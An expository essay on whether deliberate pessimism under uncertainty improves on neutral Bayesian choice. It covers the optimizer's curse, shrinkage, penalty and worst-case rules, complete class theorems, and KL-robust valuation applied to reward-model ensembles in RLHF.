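# Is deliberate pessimism only a patch for a misspecified prior?

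## What is the disagreement about?

Deliberate pessimism means valuing an uncertain option below one's best estimate of its worth, and choosing accordingly. Engineers, economists and machine learning researchers use versions of it. Many Bayesians object that a decision maker who has reasoned correctly about uncertainty gains nothing from the extra caution and usually does worse because of it. The dispute arises from a statistical effect that appears whenever someone picks the best-looking item from a list.

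Suppose a decision maker must choose one of several options. Each option has a true value, V, which is what it is worth to the person she is deciding for. She cannot observe V. She has only a proxy score, U, which is an imperfect estimate of V from a trial, a cost-benefit study or a computer model. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, illustrate the difference with a business decision. The true value is the result of an analysis with unlimited time, money and computing power, and the score is the result of a $50,000 consulting job. The obvious procedure is to choose the option with the highest score.

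### The optimizer's curse

When an analyst scores several options and picks the highest, the top score tends to be too high, even if the scores are unbiased, meaning that each one taken alone is right on average. This happens because the option with the highest score usually has a positive error. Smith and Winkler named this the optimizer's curse and illustrated it with three options that are all worth zero. Each option's score has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation one. The highest of the three scores averages 0.85, so the analyst expects 0.85 on average but gets zero.

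The expected disappointment grows with the number of options. It is 0.56 standard deviations with two options, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. Real differences between the options reduce it, because the option with the highest estimate is then more often the best one. If the three true values are −1, 0 and 1, the disappointment falls to 0.54 and the analyst picks the right option 73% of the time. The original paper gave 0.22 for that case. In a correction, Smith and Winkler (2007) traced the figure to a mistake in their simulation and reported that the curse fades much more slowly than they had first thought.

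A short proof in Ben-Haim (2019), *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, shows that the effect does not depend on normal errors or on independence. The winner's score is at least as high as the truly best option's score, and its true value is no higher. So the winner's overestimate, U − V, is at least as large as the truly best option's. Because the scores are unbiased, the truly best option's overestimate averages zero, so the winner's averages zero or more.

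An analyst can be disappointed in this way without having chosen badly. In *The optimizer's curse*, a July post on his statistics blog, Gelman (2026) attributes the curse to how the options are valued. Someone who adds up the expected payoffs of the options that looked best will overestimate the total, even if picking them was sensible. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, define disappointment as the winner's score minus its true value, and regret as the true value of the best option minus the true value of the chosen one. In the example with three worthless options, disappointment averages 0.85 and regret is zero whichever option wins. In their simulations of randomized experiments, taking the treatment with the highest raw average was the best method for keeping regret low.

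The choice itself gets worse when some scores are noisier than others. *The best cause will disappoint you* (2026), an essay on comparing charities, simulates thirty charities whose true effects all come from the same distribution, but the evaluator's errors are four times as large for half of them. A charity from the noisy half ranked first 93% of the time. A donor who ignored that half would have saved nearly twice as many lives as one who followed the ranking.

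### Prior, error model and shrinkage

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each score as evidence about the option's true value, V, and apply Bayes' rule. The decision maker needs a prior, which gives the probabilities of the possible true values before she sees any scores, and an error model, which is the distribution she assumes for the gap between score and true value. Combining these with the scores gives a posterior distribution for each option's true value. She then ranks the options by the average of that distribution, called the posterior mean, instead of by raw score.

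If the prior and the errors are both normal, the calculation is one line. Write m for the prior mean, s² for the prior variance and e² for the error variance:

posterior mean = m + [s² / (s² + e²)] × (U − m)

The fraction in brackets lies between zero and one, so the estimate falls between the score and the prior mean. This pull towards the prior mean is called shrinkage. It is stronger when the errors are larger relative to the real spread among options.

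The charity example has a prior mean of zero and a prior standard deviation of 100 lives saved per million dollars. For a well-studied charity the error has a standard deviation of 50. The fraction is 10,000 / 12,500, or 0.8, and a score of 250 shrinks to 200. For a speculative charity the error has a standard deviation of 200. The fraction drops to 0.2, and the same score of 250 shrinks to 50. A speculative charity therefore has to score four times as high as a well-studied one to draw level. In the simulations, ranking by these adjusted figures saved more lives than following the raw ranking, and more than ignoring the speculative charities. (If every charity had the same error variance and the same prior, shrinkage would lower the expectations for the winner and leave the order alone.)

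Shrinkage also helps outside toy models. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, applied it to 167 experiments at Meta, each with a replication to check the estimate against. Shrinking with the normal formula cut the average absolute error by about 12% compared with the raw estimates. A version that lets the amount of shrinkage vary between experiments cut it by about 21%.

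### What counts as pessimism

Shrinkage lowers high scores and raises low ones by the same rule, to make the estimates more accurate. Lowering high scores can look like caution, but an agent that shrinks its estimates and then takes the option with the highest posterior mean is a neutral Bayesian agent. Deliberate pessimism is whatever an agent subtracts from an option's posterior mean because the option is uncertain.

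One form of deliberate pessimism is a penalty. The agent values each option at its posterior mean minus λ posterior standard deviations, where the designer picks the penalty weight λ. If the well-studied charity scores 125 and the speculative one 550, their posterior means are 100 and 110, so the neutral agent funds the speculative charity. Their posterior standard deviations, given by √(s²e² / (s² + e²)) in the normal model, are about 45 and 89. With λ = 1, the two values become 55 and 21, so the agent funds the well-studied charity instead. Any λ above roughly 0.22 is enough to change the choice.

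Xie, He and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Cost-Aware LLM Evaluation via Bayesian Bandit Gittins Indices*, use this rule with λ = 1 to recommend a language model set-up (a choice of model, prompt and sampling settings) when they have run each candidate on only part of a benchmark. Other penalties resemble this rule less closely. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, pick among many answers from a language model by subtracting λ times an uncertainty measure from each answer's raw score, which has not been shrunk. Their measure is the prediction error of a small neural network. Part of such a penalty may only be doing what shrinkage would have done, so its success would not by itself be evidence against the neutral Bayesian's position.

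The other form is a worst-case rule. Here the agent does not settle on one probability distribution. It works with an ambiguity set, which Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, define as a family of distributions consistent with whatever the decision maker knows. For each option a, the agent finds the distribution P in the set 𝒫 that gives the lowest expected value, and it then takes the option whose lowest figure is highest:

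choose a to maximize min over P in 𝒫 of E_P[V_a]

With the same two charities, an evaluator might say only that the prior mean lies between −50 and 50. She updates each of those priors on the scores. Under the worst prior, with a mean of −50, the well-studied charity comes out at 90 and the speculative one at 70, so the choice again switches to the well-studied charity. The speculative charity's estimate falls further because it depends more on the prior. The size of the set of priors controls the degree of pessimism, and an agent with only one prior in the set is the neutral agent.

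Risk aversion differs from deliberate pessimism. A person who prefers a sure $50 to a coin flip for $100 can express that preference in the utility function, so expected utility already includes it. A deliberately pessimistic agent subtracts a further amount from expected utility because it doubts the probabilities or because its estimates are uncertain.

### What "misspecified" can mean

People who call a prior misspecified may have any of several faults in mind, and a cure for one can be useless against another.

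A prior may give the wrong weights to the possible values. Suppose true effects among charities have a standard deviation of 30, but the evaluator believes it is 100. She shrinks a well-studied charity's score of 250 to 200 when she should shrink it to about 66. Her prior still gives the true values some probability, so good enough evidence about a charity can overcome the error.

The error model may have the wrong shape. For example, an evaluator might assume normal errors when one study in fifty contains a spreadsheet slip that multiplies the result by ten. The normal formula keeps 80% of every well-studied score, however high, even though the very highest scores come mostly from slips and deserve almost no credit. Several options may also share an error, as when every estimate relies on the same doubtful survey. *The best cause will disappoint you* lists both problems among the reasons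 the textbook correction is hard to apply: long-tailed errors make the curse worse, while shared errors make it milder, so an evaluator who overlooks the sharing will correct too much.

The prior may also give the truth no weight at all. For example, every hypothesis the evaluator considers may assume that a program works as well in a new country as it did in the trial, when it doesn't. Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by a factor that depends on the evidence, so a probability of zero stays zero. More data will only shift her confidence among false hypotheses. The realizability assumption rules this case out.

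Economists use these terms more strictly. Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, uses "ambiguity" for doubt about which distribution in a set is correct, assuming one of them is, and "misspecification" for the possibility that none is. Hansen and Sargent, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, similarly distinguish not knowing how to weight the models from not knowing how the models are wrong. The claim that pessimism only patches a misspecified prior uses "misspecified" in the looser sense, which covers all of these faults.

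### The two positions

Bayesians think the neutral agent is already cautious enough. It shrinks its estimates towards its prior, an adjustment Smith and Winkler call "disciplined skepticism", and if its prior and error model are correct, it is not disappointed on average. Any further deduction can then only steer it towards options with a lower expected value. If a decision maker still distrusts the speculative charity after shrinkage, she evidently expects larger errors or smaller effects than her prior allows for. On this view, she should put that belief in her prior, where others can inspect it and evidence can correct it. Sims (2001), in *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty*, made a similar argument against worst-case rules in monetary policy. He accepted them as shortcuts for constructing a prior when time is short, but denied that they improve on expected utility. An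 agent that applies such a rule separately to each new set of choices may act in ways that fit no single prior, and may even accept a package of bets that is certain to lose money. Sims also thought the rules drew attention to the wrong doubts. The papers he criticized covered errors in the coefficients of linear models but left out the danger of a deflationary spiral.

Defenders of robust rules accept the mathematics but reject the premise. Demski (2019), in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, points out that the argument works only if the agent's probabilities are correct, or are at least its exact beliefs, and that a prior someone can write down and compute with is neither. The agent is a small part of the world it is trying to model. A weighted average of many slightly wrong hypotheses is still slightly wrong, and hard optimization can find the options where the error matters. Experience can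 correct the estimates an agent makes often, but a powerful search turns up extreme options that the agent has rarely or never met, and an opponent may be deliberately looking for its errors. Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020) formalize this worry in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*. Their decision maker has a set of models she can defend on scientific grounds but fears that none is correct, so she also guards against distributions outside the set, giving them less influence the further away they lie. Smith and Winkler's remedy needs probability densities for the true values and for the errors, and Ben-Haim asks, "where do you get these pdf's?" A decision maker who knows that her densities are wrong, but not in which direction, has no better prior to switch to, so the robust side offers her a penalty or a worst-case rule instead.

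## Why would a correct posterior leave nothing for pessimism to do?

The Bayesian case against pessimism rests on a theorem. If the prior and error model are correct, the option with the highest posterior mean is worth, on average, exactly what the agent expected, and no other rule for choosing gives a higher average value.

### The proof

Write D for all the evidence the agent has seen, which here means the full list of scores. The posterior mean of option a is

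M_a(D) = E[V_a | D]

The neutral Bayesian agent picks the option with the largest M_a(D). Call this winner w. The agent worked out w from D alone, so learning that w won gives it no information beyond D. The winner's expected true value, given D, is therefore just its posterior mean:

E[V_w | D] = M_w(D)

Averaging both sides over all the evidence the agent might have seen gives E[V_w] = E[M_w(D)]. The agent's estimate therefore equals the true value on average, so the expected disappointment is zero.

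Suppose another rule, based on a penalty, a worst case or a hunch, picks option b using the same evidence. The expected true value of b given D is M_b(D), which cannot exceed M_w(D) because w has the largest posterior mean. This holds for every possible D, so it also holds on average. Tossing a coin between options doesn't help either, since the expected value is then a weighted average of their posterior means.

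The highest of several unbiased scores tends to overestimate the true value of its option, an effect called the optimizer's curse. An unbiased score is right on average when the true value is held fixed and the errors vary. The mean of a correct posterior instead holds the scores fixed and averages over the true values that could have produced them, so choosing an option based on the scores does not bias it.

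Suppose three options have true values drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their scores have independent normal errors with the same mean and standard deviation. The highest score averages 1.20. The shrinkage fraction is one half, so the winner's posterior mean averages 0.60, and so does its true value. An analyst who believed the raw score would be disappointed by 0.60 on average. A Bayesian would pick the same option but expect its value to be the posterior mean, so the average disappointment would be zero.

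### Where the proof needs a correct prior

The agent computes M_w(D) from its own prior and error model, but the winner's average true value depends on how the world generates true values and scores. The proof sets these equal in the line E[V_w | D] = M_w(D), which is valid only if the true values come from the agent's prior and the scores from its error model.

If the agent in the example wrongly believes that true values have a standard deviation of 2, it keeps 80% of each score instead of half. It expects 0.96 from the winner but gets 0.60. It still picks the right option, because all three scores shrink by the same fraction. With unequal errors, the wrong prior could also change the choice.

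Even with a correct prior, the guarantee holds on average over possible worlds, not in each one. Suppose the three options are all worth zero. The winner's posterior mean then averages 0.42, and the agent is disappointed. If all three are worth 2, the agent expects 1.42 and does 0.58 better than expected. Under a correct prior, these surprises cancel on average, but the guarantee doesn't show how badly the agent might do in an unfavourable world.

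An analyst can arrive at a correct prior without a lucky guess by using hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which estimates the spread of true values from the options themselves, together with the value of each option. In his post *The optimizer's curse*, Gelman points out that Smith and Winkler's paper and one he co-wrote a year later both use this method. It works best with many comparable options, and the analyst still has to assume a shape for the distribution of true values.

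### What a penalty costs

Suppose option A has a posterior mean of 1.0 and standard deviation of 0.2, and option B has a mean of 1.3 and standard deviation of 1.0. The neutral agent takes B. An agent that penalizes standard deviation with weight λ = 0.5 values A at 1.0 − 0.1 = 0.9 and B at 1.3 − 0.5 = 0.8, so it takes A and gives up 0.3 in expectation.

Any λ above 0.375 produces this switch. With a smaller penalty, or one that subtracts the same amount from every option, the agent still takes B and loses nothing. When a penalty does change a choice between two options, the loss is the gap between their posterior means. That gap can be no larger than λ times the difference between their standard deviations, or 0.4 in this case.

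In return, the pessimist gets a lower chance of a result below zero. If both posteriors are normal, that chance is about 10% for B and practically zero for A. But any special dread of such a result belongs in V, as risk aversion does, and B's posterior mean would then already be lower.

The disadvantage of choosing A is clearer when the choice is repeated. Over a hundred such choices with independent errors, an agent that always takes B expects to finish 30 points ahead of one that always takes A, and has a more than 99% chance of finishing ahead. If all hundred estimates of B instead share a single error, the expected lead is still 30 points, but the chance of finishing ahead falls to about 62%, the same as for a single choice.

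### The charge of double counting

Bayesians also object that the penalty marks B down a second time for the same uncertainty. Suppose A and B come from a prior with mean 0 and variance 2. B's score has an error variance of 2 as well, so shrinkage halves the score, and B's posterior mean of 1.3 came from a raw score of 2.6. A's error variance is only about 0.04, so its posterior mean of 1.0 came from a raw score of 1.02. Shrinkage has therefore already lowered B by 1.3 points and A by 0.02 to account for noise. The penalty subtracts another 0.5 from B and 0.1 from A for the same noise.

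The error variance e² enters both the shrinkage fraction and the posterior standard deviation that the penalty multiplies, so the penalty makes a second deduction for noise that shrinkage already accounts for. A second deduction would make sense if noisy scores were inflated by more than the error model predicts, but they aren't if that model is correct.

The two adjustments also affect poor scores differently. If an option as noisy as B has a raw score of −2.6, shrinkage raises its estimate to −1.3, because a score that bad is probably partly bad luck. The penalty then lowers the estimate to −1.8. An unevaluated option keeps the prior mean of 0 under shrinkage, but the penalty lowers its value to −0.71, even though such options are worth zero on average.

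Uncertainty can still matter to a neutral agent that will choose again later, but it usually counts in an option's favour. Suppose the agent chooses twice between A and B and learns the true value of whatever it picks first. If it starts with B, it can keep B when B turns out well and switch to A when it doesn't, so the two rounds are worth 2.87 in expectation. Starting with A is worth 2.31. B's lead grows from 0.3 to 0.56 because there is more to learn about B.

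### Coherence

Another argument against penalties is that they can make an agent's choices inconsistent over time. In the 1950s the statistician Leonard Savage built a theory of rational choice around what he called the sure-thing principle. If someone would prefer B to A after learning that an event had happened, and also after learning that it hadn't, she should prefer B before she knows. Ranking options by posterior mean satisfies this principle, because today's mean is the average of the means the agent might hold tomorrow. Standard deviations instead tend to fall as information arrives, and the penalty falls with them.

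The numbers for A and B can produce a violation. Suppose B is worth 1.0 with probability 11/12 and 4.6 with probability 1/12. Its mean is 1.3 and its standard deviation is almost exactly 1.0, as before, so the agent with λ = 0.5 still prefers A, at 0.9 against 0.8. Tomorrow the agent will learn which value B has. With no uncertainty left to penalize, it will value B at 1.0 or 4.6, both above A's 0.9. The agent knows today that it will prefer B tomorrow, yet it takes A. If switching costs 0.05, it will pay the fee and end up with B minus 0.05, when it could have avoided the fee by choosing B today.

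The trouble arises partly because a standard deviation counts an unexpectedly good result as heavily as a bad one. A worst-case rule with uncertainty only about the probability of the 4.6 would value B at 1.0 or more and choose it. Such rules can still produce reversals in other situations, when the distribution that is worst today is no longer the worst after the news. Their designers can prevent this by restricting which ambiguity sets they allow. The penalized agent can avoid the fee more crudely, by settling on a plan at the start and sticking to it, but it then has to keep A after learning that B is better.

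The robust side's best reply is that coherence doesn't guarantee accuracy, because a coherent agent's choices all fit one prior and that prior may be badly wrong. Suppose B's posterior mean is 0.5 too high because the prior was too generous to untested options. B's true average value is then 0.8, and the neutral agent loses 0.2 on average every time it prefers B to A. Occasionally wasting a fee of 0.05 may be worth it to avoid that loss. A Bayesian would answer that the prior on untested options should be lowered, which assumes that a penalty can be rewritten as a prior. Still, the robust side's reply considerably weakens the coherence argument. The reversals are a reason to look for something better than a penalty, but they don't establish that an agent with a doubtful prior would do better without one.

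### Average reward and other measures

Machine learning researchers face the same choice when they train a system on old records. A shop might have only its records of which product it showed each visitor and whether the visitor clicked, and need to decide from them what to show next. Aouali, Brunel and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Large Action Spaces*, compare the neutral agent's rule, which they call greedy, with a penalized one, which they call pessimistic. They measure how far a rule's reward falls short of the best possible, averaged over problems drawn from the prior and over the records each problem might produce. They prove that no rule beats the greedy one on this measure, by essentially the argument above.

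Their analysis also helps explain why pessimism looks so good in other theoretical work. The greedy rule's shortfall is at most the sum of two terms:

(true value of the best action − its estimate) + (estimate of the chosen action − its true value)

The second term is the disappointment, and under a correct posterior it averages zero, so no penalty is needed to control it. Without a prior, nothing guarantees a zero average. A theorist who wants a bound for every possible problem can control the term by replacing each estimate with a lower confidence bound, so that the chosen action's estimate rarely exceeds its true value. Aouali and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work had proved pessimism optimal in that setting.

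They also ran the two rules against each other in simulation. Each problem had 100 or 1,000 actions, and ten numbers described each visitor. The values of the actions were correlated through 5, 10 or 20 hidden factors. The system learned from up to 2,000 records in which the actions had been picked at random. Both rules used the same posterior, so only the penalty differed. Its weight was

√(d + 2√(d log(1/δ)) + 2 log(1/δ))

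where d = 10 is the number of visitor features and δ is the allowed chance that the confidence interval misses the truth. That makes the weight at least 3.2 for any δ, and 5.2 at δ = 0.05. The greedy rule earned the higher average reward. Aouali (2026), in *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces*, a doctoral thesis, reports the same comparison with the same outcome.

These simulations are weak evidence about pessimism in practice. The researchers drew the problems from the agent's own prior, so the theorem already determined which rule would win on average. A penalty of more than three standard deviations is also severe. The thesis does include tests in which Aouali made the prior wrong by adding random amounts to its means and covariances. These amounts ranged from between 0.5 and 1.0 in the mildest test to between 1.5 and 2.0 in the most severe. Performance fell as the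 errors grew, and wrong means did more damage than wrong covariances. The greedy system still beat a simpler Bayesian method that learned about each action separately. However, those tests did not include a pessimistic rule, and the thesis lists guarantees under a wrong prior as an open question. In a later chapter, Aouali himself recommends pessimism for methods that reweight the logged rewards.

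Aouali and colleagues contrast their own measure with an earlier one that favours pessimism, which holds the records fixed and counts only the uncertainty that remains. The greedy rule has the highest expected reward for every possible set of records, so fixing the records can't explain why the earlier measure favours pessimism. That measure must be based on something other than average reward, such as a result the agent can be confident of reaching.

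Petrik, Tennenholtz and Ghavamzadeh (2023), in *Bayesian Regret Minimization in Offline Bandits*, show that even a demand for confidence can mean two things. An agent may want a reward it can be 90% sure of exceeding. For normal posteriors, that reward is the posterior mean minus 1.28 standard deviations, so a penalty on uncertainty is exactly the right tool. The reward is 0.74 for A and 0.02 for B, which makes A the better choice. (Similarly, λ = 0.5 ranks options by the 31st percentile of their posteriors.) Or the agent may want to be 90% sure that its regret, the amount by which the best option beats its choice, stays below some limit. B is then the better choice. If the two posteriors are independent, the limit is 1.01 for B and 1.61 for A, because an agent that chooses A could miss a much larger reward from B.

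Petrik and colleagues prove that the damage can be large. They consider one option that is certainly worth zero and several uncertain ones whose posterior means are λ standard deviations above zero. The penalty lowers every uncertain option's score to zero, and the tie-break favours the safe one. The regret of that choice grows with λ, while their upper bound on the greedy rule's regret doesn't depend on λ. In simulations averaged over 100 runs, the greedy rule also clearly beat a published penalty method, whose formula sets the weight at 7.6 for problems with five options and 24 for those with fifty. They tried other weights and found none that beat the greedy rule. Their own algorithm, which randomises over several options, did best, so the neutral agent isn't optimal on this measure either. Here too the prior was correct by construction, which nobody can arrange in the offline reinforcement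 learning benchmarks where pessimism became well known.

### When an alarming choice is optimal

Some choices made by a neutral Bayesian agent look so reckless that people take them as proof that the method is flawed. They often blame Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. An example from AI alignment research suggests a different explanation.

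A robot moves along a row of three squares, one step per turn. It is unsure which of two reward functions expresses what its owner wants. One gives a point for each turn spent on the left square, and the other gives a point for each turn on the right. The robot assigns them probabilities of 50.1% and 49.9%, and it will never learn more. The neutral robot goes left and stays there. This earns an expected 0.501 points per turn, though it looks fanatical given a difference of only 0.2 percentage points. Walking back and forth between the ends earns only 0.25, because the robot spends half its turns on the middle square. Even someone who cared only about the right square would accept the robot's rule before knowing which side it would favor, since an even chance of a point every turn is better than a guaranteed average of a quarter point.

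If the stated beliefs are complete, the robot is doing nothing wrong. People who still find its behaviour alarming probably know something about real goals that the example leaves out. For instance, real goals have diminishing returns, so a world with twice the friendship and no fun is worse than one with both. Suppose the value of each further turn on a square falls slowly, with the logarithm of the number of turns already spent there. The best plan then keeps returning to both ends, whatever nonzero probabilities the robot started with.

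Goals can also help or hinder one another. If we add a square that gives 0.7 points under the first reward function and 0.5 under the second, the robot chooses it, because its expected reward rises to 0.60. The robot also chooses the new square if it gives 1.5 and −0.1 instead, but then, if the second function is the right one, its owner ends up worse off than with nothing. People who expect such conflicts between real goals have good reason to worry about small errors in the probabilities.

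The model may also leave out facts that affect the probabilities or the reward scales. Real human goals are complicated, so a prior that favours simple hypotheses will give them too little weight. A better prior deals with this problem. Real goals may also be hard to achieve, in which case an agent that maximizes expected reward will put its effort into whichever candidate goals are easiest to score highly on. Putting the rewards on a common scale largely deals with that. In each case, the cause for alarm is a fact that belongs in the model, and once it is included, the neutral agent acts on it without an added penalty. This remedy fails when the owner's real goal is missing from the robot's list, because reweighting the listed goals cannot add it.

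## Can every pessimistic choice be rewritten as an ordinary choice under another prior?

When someone marks an option down because it is uncertain, a Bayesian tends to reply that she must really hold a different prior. Taken literally, this is the mathematical claim that for any pessimistic choice, there is some prior under which a neutral Bayesian agent would have chosen the same thing. The claim is nearly true of a single choice but often fails for several choices taken together. Even when a suitable prior exists, it can change while the evidence stays the same.

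### Wald's complete class theorem

The statistician Abraham Wald proved the central result, the complete class theorem, in the 1940s. It shows that, under certain conditions, every admissible decision rule is the best rule for some prior. A decision rule is a complete plan for what to choose after each possible set of evidence. It is admissible if no other rule does at least as well on average whatever the truth is, and better for at least one possible truth.

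*Aggregation of Pareto optimal models* (2021) explains the geometric argument. Suppose a farmer must plant before she knows whether the year will be wet or dry. Rice yields 10 in a wet year and nothing in a dry one, millet does the reverse, and sorghum yields 6 either way. Each crop can be plotted as a point, with wet-year yield on one axis and dry-year yield on the other. The farmer can also split her field to reach any point between these three, so the reachable points fill a shape without dents. An admissible plan lies on the upper right edge, where a straight line can touch the shape without cutting into it. The slope of that line gives the prior, a pair of weights for wet and dry years under which no other plan has a higher average yield.

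A pessimist who judges each crop by its worst year plants sorghum. A neutral farmer who puts the chance of a wet year between 40% and 60% also plants sorghum. *On Experiments* (2025) makes the strong general claim that picking an admissible algorithm is equivalent to picking a prior. If that is right, a pessimist either has a prior or is using an inadmissible rule, one that some other rule beats.

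However, the theorem applies only if the agent can mix options, either by dividing resources or by tossing a coin. Suppose sorghum yields only 4 and the farmer must plant the whole field with one crop. The pessimist still picks sorghum, since the other two can yield nothing. But whatever the chance of a wet year, either rice or millet has an expected yield of at least 5, so no prior supports her choice. If she can split the field, she prefers half rice and half millet, which yields 5 in any weather.

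The link between admissible rules and priors also depends on how many truths are possible, as Duanmu and Roy (2016) set out in *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk*. Every admissible rule is Bayesian if there are finitely many possible truths and losses are finite, but with infinitely many truths an admissible rule may only be a limit of Bayesian rules. For example, suppose an analyst reports one option's raw score as her estimate, without shrinking it. If errors are normal, the true value could be any number and the penalty for a mistake is its square, then no rule dominates hers. Yet no prior produces her rule exactly. A normal prior with a finite variance, for instance, always shrinks the score a little, and her rule is the limit as that variance grows without bound.

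Limits of this kind can be bad rules. The statistician Charles Stein showed in the 1950s that when an analyst estimates three or more such values and measures accuracy by total squared error, another rule dominates reporting the raw scores. Duanmu and Roy restore a general link by allowing priors built from infinitely large and infinitely small numbers, but a decision maker is unlikely to recognize such a prior as her own beliefs.

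### Least favourable priors

A worst-case rule usually corresponds to a particular prior, called the least favourable prior. This is the prior an opponent would pick to make the agent do as badly as possible, given that the agent will respond with the best rule for that prior. *On the Bayesness, minimaxity, and admissibility of point estimators of allelic frequencies* (2015), a paper on estimating how common gene variants are, uses a test for finding such a prior. If the best rule for some prior has the same average loss whatever the truth is, then that rule has the lowest possible worst-case loss, and the prior is least favourable.

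A textbook case shows what such priors look like. A researcher gives a drug to n patients, sees x of them recover and wants to estimate the recovery rate. She wants the smallest possible worst-case squared error. Her best estimate is

(x + √n/2) / (n + √n)

With 100 patients and 90 recoveries, this gives 86% rather than 90%. A neutral Bayesian would report the same figure if she had been about 95% sure beforehand that the rate lay between 21% and 79%. If the researcher plans to treat 10,000 patients instead, she must act as if she had been 95% sure that the rate lay between 40% and 60%. The least favourable prior concentrates around one half because rates near one half are the hardest to estimate, and it narrows because the trial is larger, even though nothing about the drug has changed.

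The statistician I. J. Good proposed a test for such cases in 1952. He wrote that a worst-case solution is reasonable "if and only if the least favorable initial distribution is reasonable" given what one believes. By this test, the worst-case solution may be reasonable for the researcher with 100 patients but probably isn't for the one with 10,000. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) applies a similar test after the data arrive, by updating the least favourable prior on the evidence and checking whether a researcher would find the resulting action compelling. In several examples, the updated beliefs are unreasonable.

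Sims thinks worst-case rules are no improvement on expected utility, but he still finds it useful to compute these priors. His reason is that someone who decides by habit or convention may never realize that her procedure implies a prior she would firmly reject if she saw it written down.

### One prior for each choice, but not for all of them

Suppose an urn contains red and black balls in unknown proportions, and the agent thinks only that the share of red lies between 40% and 60%. She can bet on drawing red, on drawing black, or on a fair coin, and each bet pays 1 if she wins. Under a worst-case rule, the bets on red and black are each worth 0.4, and the bet on the coin is worth 0.5. She therefore prefers the coin to red, which fits a prior that red is less likely than black. She also prefers the coin to black, which fits the opposite prior, so no single prior fits both preferences.

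Daniel Ellsberg made this pattern famous in 1961, and many people share the preference. A Bayesian can call it a mistake, but she can't attribute it to an unusual prior.

Rules based on regret are harder still to rewrite. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) studies a planner who minimizes the largest regret she could suffer across three scenarios. In one example, no set of probabilities for the scenarios would lead a neutral planner to the option this rule selects. In another, a planner who follows the rule and is offered two options at a time chooses y over x, z over y, and x over z. A neutral planner with a fixed prior ranks options by giving each a single number, so her preferences cannot form a cycle.

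Whether a pessimistic choice can be rewritten this way also depends on when the agent applies its pessimism. An agent with a set of priors can fix a complete plan before seeing any evidence, guarding against the prior that is worst for the plan as a whole. Or it can wait for the evidence, update every prior in the set and guard against whichever posterior is then worst. The two procedures agree when the agent has only one prior, but *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) points out that they generally differ when it has a set of priors, so the designer has to pick one. The plan made in advance is still optimal under a least favourable prior, at least under the theorem's conditions. Rewriting the choices of the agent that waits may take a different prior for each body of evidence it might see.

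### The KL-robust formula

Robust rules that charge the opponent for unlikely distributions, instead of confining it to a fixed set, give a formula simple enough to examine closely. Let r be an option's uncertain payoff and p the agent's posterior distribution for it. An imaginary adversary may replace p by another distribution q, but it pays for doing so. The price is β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

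KL(q‖p) = E_q[log(q(r) / p(r))]

which is zero when q equals p and grows as they separate. It is infinite if q allows a payoff that p rules out. The robust value of the option is

min over q of E_q[r] + β KL(q‖p)

A large β makes distortion expensive and keeps the agent close to neutral, while a small β gives the adversary more freedom.

To find the minimum, write Z for E_p[exp(−r/β)] and define a tilted distribution:

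q*(r) = p(r) exp(−r/β) / Z

This takes p and moves probability from high payoffs to low ones. Solving the definition for p and substituting it into the divergence turns the adversary's objective into

β KL(q‖q*) − β log Z

The second term doesn't depend on q. The first can't be negative and is zero only when q = q*. The adversary therefore picks q*, and the robust value is

−β log E_p[exp(−r/β)]

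If p is normal with mean μ and variance σ², then E_p[exp(−r/β)] equals exp(−μ/β + σ²/(2β²)). Taking the logarithm and multiplying by −β leaves

μ − σ²/(2β)

In this case the adversary lowers the mean by σ²/β, but the distortion term offsets half of that shift, so the net penalty is σ²/(2β).

This penalty is proportional to the variance. The more familiar penalty of λ posterior standard deviations comes from the same problem when the KL divergence is capped instead of penalized. If the adversary can choose any q with KL(q‖p) ≤ κ, the lowest mean it can reach for a normal p is μ − √(2κ)σ. So λ = √(2κ), and λ = 1 corresponds to an ambiguity set of radius κ = 0.5.

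*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann et al., 2026) uses the formula to connect several rules that engineers had treated as separate heuristics. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to write answers that score well with a reward model, a network that has learned to predict human preferences. Engineers sometimes train several reward models and combine their scores by taking the average, the minimum, or the average minus a multiple of the variance. The robust value approaches the average as β grows without limit and the minimum as β approaches zero. When p is normal, the robust value is exactly the average minus 1/(2β) times the variance.

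The unification also shows that the variance penalty can fail when β is small. Suppose eight of ten reward models give an answer a score of 1 and two give it 0, so the average is 0.8 and the variance is 0.16. At β = 1, the variance formula gives 0.72, close to the exact robust value of 0.70. At β = 0.05, the formula gives −0.8, while the exact value is 0.08. Any weighted average of the ten scores must lie between 0 and 1, so no prior over the models can justify a value of −0.8.

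### Why the Bayesian and robust readings have opposite signs

Hahami and colleagues derive a second formula from what they present as a Bayesian starting point, and it rewards uncertainty:

β log E_p[exp(r/β)]

For a normal p this equals μ + σ²/(2β), whereas the robust value is μ − σ²/(2β). If the earlier options A (mean 1.0, standard deviation 0.2) and B (mean 1.3, standard deviation 1.0) are independent and β = 1, this formula gives 1.02 for A and 1.80 for B, while the robust formula gives 0.98 and 0.80. A neutral Bayesian agent values the options at their means, 1.0 and 1.3, so it would be odd if Bayes' rule implied a bonus for uncertainty.

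The bonus arises because the derivation assumes the agent has observed that its answer succeeded. The derivation uses control as inference, which treats choosing an answer as inferring which answers probably led to that success. It also assumes that an answer with reward r succeeds with probability exp(r/β), after shifting rewards so that the highest possible reward is zero. Because the exponential gets steeper as r increases, a chance of a reward far above the mean adds more to the probability of success than an equal chance of a reward equally far below the mean takes away. An uncertain answer therefore explains the success better than a certain answer with the same mean reward.

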